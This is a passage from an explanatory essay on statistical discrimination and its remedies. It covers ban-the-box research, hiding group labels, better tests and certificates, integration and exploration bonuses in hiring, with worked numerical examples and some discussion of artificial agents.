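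Agan and Starr think employers used race to guess who had a record, and exaggerated the real difference between groups. A rough calculation supports this. An earlier version of their paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call applicants without one. If employers who could no longer ask had applied the same penalty using the estimated rates, the racial gap in callbacks would have grown from 7% to about 16%. It grew to 43%, as if employers assumed that about 70% of Black applicants had a record. Conviction rates are probably higher among young men than in the whole population, but hardly that high.

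The effect on employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, found that the policies led employers to discriminate against minority men. According to EconoFact, a site where economists write about policy, employment fell by 5.1% among young Black men without a college degree. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the 2020 study recorded the laws. The result hardly changed in one national survey but was no longer statistically significant in another.

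Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, treat a conviction itself as the group label and ask what happens when employers can't see it. In their model, fewer members of the disadvantaged group have had the opportunity to acquire skills. Hiding the label can help or hurt either side of the market, and can help both.

The test and payoffs from the worked example show how hiding color can help. Suppose training costs 0.5 for workers who have the opportunity and is impossible for everyone else. The groups are equal in size, and 60% of green workers but only 40% of blue workers have the opportunity. Employers who see color will be strict with blue workers, because even if all 40% trained, the share would be below the line for leniency. Training is then worth only 1/3 to a blue worker, less than it costs, so none train and employers earn nothing from the group. If employers can't see color, up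 to 50% of the whole pool can train, which is enough for employers to be lenient. Every blue worker who has the opportunity then trains, and employers earn 0.08 per blue worker.

If the opportunity rates are 45% and 30% instead, the pooled rate is only 37.5%. Hiding color then makes employers strict with everyone, and green workers stop training too.

Patty and Penn assume that employers and workers always reach the most efficient equilibrium. In their model, hiding the label therefore has no effect when the groups have equal opportunities. They note that in Coate and Loury's model, the effect of hiding the label depends on which equilibrium the market reaches without it. In the worked example, that equilibrium depends on the sizes of the groups.

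### How a learner recovers a hidden label

Deleting color from an agent's input doesn't help much if something else reveals it. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and 80% of blue workers but only 20% of green ones write in a certain style. Of the workers who write this way, 39% have trained, compared with 55% of the rest. A reward learner will become stricter with workers who write in this style, even if it never sees their color.

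Workers who know that their style counts against them will then train at the 33% rate, whatever their color, and the rest at 60%. On average, 39% of blue workers and 55% of green ones train, so the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 16. In this example, some of the gap remains if style matches color for more than about 64% of workers.

A worker's past treatment can also reveal the label. Under the original unequal standards, employers reject 89% of blue workers and 24% of green ones. If the groups are equal in size, a worker who was rejected in the last round has a 79% chance of being blue. An employer that sees job histories could therefore keep discriminating after the colors are hidden.

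A designer can check for such leaks by training a separate program to guess the hidden color from everything else the employer sees. If the program does better than chance, the employer may be able to guess the color too. Removing every clue can also remove useful evidence, since a job history shows something about the worker's skill as well as its color.

### Better evidence

Suppose a better test gives qualified workers a clear pass more often, so that the share with unclear results falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Under the strict standard, a trained blue worker now gets the job half the time, so 50% of blue workers train. The dividing line also moves, to

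p × 1/2 × 0.8 ≥ (1 − p) × 0.4 × 1

or p ≥ 1/2. Employers now break even when they accept an unclear result from a blue worker. The bad outcome is no longer stable, because leniency becomes profitable as soon as slightly more blue workers train. If the share with unclear results falls even slightly below 1/2, the bad outcome disappears altogether, and both groups end up at 60%.

A test that catches more unqualified workers can have the same effect, but only if the improvement is large enough:

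| Unqualified workers with unclear results | Stable outcomes for each group |
|---|---|
| More than 51% | Strict only |
| Between 27% and 51% | Strict or lenient |
| Less than 27% | Lenient only |

In the top row, employers are strict with everyone, so identical groups can't end up unequal. A moderate improvement in the test makes the good outcome possible, but one group may reach it without the other. As in the models of Echenique and Li and of Che and colleagues, better information can create discrimination at first, then remove it as the information improves further.

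Some evidence from the labor market suggests that employers rely less on race when they can check the trait they care about. EconoFact reports that employment of low-skilled Black men rose by 7% to 30% when employers could test for drugs. When governments banned employers from checking credit histories, Black job-seekers became 7% to 16% less likely to find work. The Cato Institute's *Does 'Ban the Box' Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* makes the same point about personality tests.

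But more evidence doesn't help everyone in a group. Agan and Starr cite research by Finlay on states that put criminal records online. Black workers without a record did better there, but the overall effect on young Black men seems to have been negative. These studies are also about traits workers already had, so they can't show whether better evidence leads more people to invest.

#### Certificates

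A certificate can have the same effect as a better test. Suppose a trained worker with an unclear test result can buy one for 0.3, and an untrained worker can't get one at any price. A trained worker is then certain to get the job and buys a certificate two thirds of the time, at an average cost of 0.2. Training is therefore worth 0.8, so 80% of blue workers train.

Employers gain by demanding certificates from green workers too, because this keeps out the untrained ones. Certification ends the discrimination here. Both groups end up at 80%, and employers earn 0.64 per worker, twice as much as under the lenient standard. Blue workers' average payoff rises from 0.06 to 0.32, but green workers' falls from 0.58 to 0.32.

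A certificate for an AI agent would have to apply to a particular version, because a new model or new tools can change what the agent can do. The certifier would also have to keep the test tasks secret from developers. None of the experiments described here tests whether certification would make agents or their developers invest more.

### Mixing the groups

So far, a worker's training cost hasn't depended on what anyone else does. Chaudhuri and Sethi (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects*, assume instead that training is cheaper for people whose neighbors are skilled. They ask whether integration, meaning more contact between the groups, could then end a self-fulfilling stereotype. The trained share among a worker's neighbors is

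d × share of own group + (1 − d) × share of whole population

where d is 1 under complete segregation and 0 under complete integration.

With the shares from the worked example, halfway integration (d = 0.5) would change the two groups' surroundings as follows:

| Blue share of the population | Trained neighbors of blue workers | Trained neighbors of green workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% → 45% | 60% → 59% |
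| 70% | 33% → 37% | 60% → 51% |

Chaudhuri and Sethi prove that as long as the stereotype survives, integration raises skill in the disadvantaged group and lowers it in the other. Past some level of integration, the unequal outcome may no longer be possible. Both groups then move to the same skill level, which may be higher or lower than either group's previous level.

Integration can make both groups more skilled if the disadvantaged group is small and skilled neighbors matter most where few people are skilled. It can make both groups less skilled if the disadvantaged group is large and skilled neighbors matter most where many people are already skilled. In some intermediate cases, the stereotype survives even complete integration. The published version, *Statistical Discrimination with Peer Effects* (2008), describes the same threshold in terms of social networks.

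Artificial agents could have such neighbors if they shared notes or tools, as the agents on Anthropic's forum could. A blue agent could improve more easily if it could copy tools from green ones. If every agent has to learn alone, mixing the groups doesn't change how hard it is to train.

Contact can also change beliefs directly. The University of Cape Town assigned some students to roommates at random. *Interaction, Stereotypes and Performance* reports that white students who lived with a roommate of another race in their first year had weaker negative stereotypes of Black people on an implicit association test. Köster and colleagues' agents lost their preference for the familiar color after enough contact. These results are evidence that contact can correct a false impression, but they do not show that it makes people or agents invest more.

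### Exploration bonuses

Random exploration wastes many trials on options the learner already knows well. An exploration bonus instead rewards the learner for trying uncertain options. Komiyama and Noda's subsidy does the same, but an employer can build a bonus into its own decision rule.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed such a rule for choosing which applicants to interview. It scores each applicant by

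score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is large for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the firm's interview records. If color were the only characteristic, and 50 of 1,000 past interviews had been with blue applicants, the bonus would add 0.27 to a blue applicant's score and 0.01 to a green applicant's. After another 150 interviews with blue applicants, it would add only 0.13 to a blue applicant's score.

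Li and colleagues tested the rule on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. They trained their programs on records from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. They compared the rule with supervised learning, which picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired and gives no bonus for uncertainty.

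| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Supervised learning with a quota | about 19% | about 10% |
| Exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration bonus, without race or gender | 14% | slightly under 27% |

The programs' hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted qualities that the records don't show. That seems unlikely, because stricter recruiters did not choose better applicants.

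With race and gender hidden, the program still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters had, but most of the gain disappeared. The program still had data on related characteristics such as geography. It also gave larger bonuses to Asian applicants, who made up most of the pool but no longer counted as typical without data on race.

This is good evidence that a firm can interview a more varied group and still find people it wants to hire, but weaker evidence that exploration corrects false beliefs. The programs could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed, and Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning during the 16 months. But in a simulation where Black applicants steadily became more likely to be hired, the program with the bonus detected the change much sooner than supervised learning did.

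When Li and colleagues simulated a decline in the quality of candidates from a minority group, the program with the exploration bonus sharply cut how many of them it selected. An employer that cares only about quality should do the same. But this response is also why exploration can fail to correct a self-fulfilling belief, since single trials only confirm the belief.

#### When exploration lasts long enough

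In the worked example, an employer loses 0.18 on average when it hires a blue worker with an unclear result, and the outcomes of individual hires vary by about 0.9 around that average. After n such hires, a bonus of the same kind is worth about 1.96 × 0.9 / √n. The employer will therefore make about 90 trial hires, costing roughly 17 times the wage in total, before the bonus becomes too small to cover the expected loss.

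If only one small employer explores, workers barely respond, and the employer becomes more certain that it was right to be strict. But employers with similar records would have similar exploration bonuses, so they would all explore at about the same time. This could give them the coordination they would almost never achieve through independent random trials.

If each employer meets ten blue workers with unclear results per round, every employer will stay lenient for at least nine rounds, which is long enough for the trained share to pass 3/7. If each employer meets 200 per round, it will finish its trials before the first round is half over, and workers won't have had time to respond. An employer that learns very quickly may therefore need a rule that keeps it lenient for a fixed number of rounds.

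Li and colleagues warn that their bonus may be less useful if every firm adopts it, because the firms would compete for the same overlooked applicants. They also leave open how a change in hiring would affect the skills future applicants acquire.

### Matching the remedy to the source

Correcting beliefs about ability does little to change a convention about who gets the larger share. Hiding the label works in the demand game, because agents can't claim more from teal partners if they can't tell who is teal. The hierarchies in Rachum and colleagues' experiment also depended on agents being able to tell each other apart.

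In the table, "proved" means that a theorem or calculation establishes the result in a model, even when the result is that the remedy fails. The table omits the lasting gains at American federal contractors because it is unclear which source of inequality applied there.

| Remedy | Inherited correlation | Sampling trap | Convention about shares | Self-fulfilling belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the label | Should work if nothing else reveals it: untested | Should work if nothing else reveals it: untested | Removes the group gap: proved; similar result tested on artificial agents | Makes groups equal, at the good or the bad level: proved |
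| Better evidence | Reduces reliance on the label: tested on people and on artificial agents | Reduces sorting by group: tested on artificial agents | Should have no effect: untested | Ends it if good enough, but can also make it possible: proved |
| Integration | Weakens stereotypes: tested on people | Removes bias toward the familiar color: tested on artificial agents | Untested | Can end it, at a higher or lower skill level: proved |
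| Exploration | Should work if the agent is still learning: untested | Cures it: proved; weakens stereotypes: tested on people | Can lead to equal shares, but very slowly: proved | Fails alone, can work if coordinated and sustained: proved |
| Quota | Untested | A temporary interview quota helps: tested on artificial agents | Untested | Can end it or lead to patronizing standards: proved; mixed results when tested on people |
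| Hiring subsidy | Untested | Works: proved; also tested on people and on artificial agents | Untested | Works if the size and duration are right: proved; faded when tested on people |
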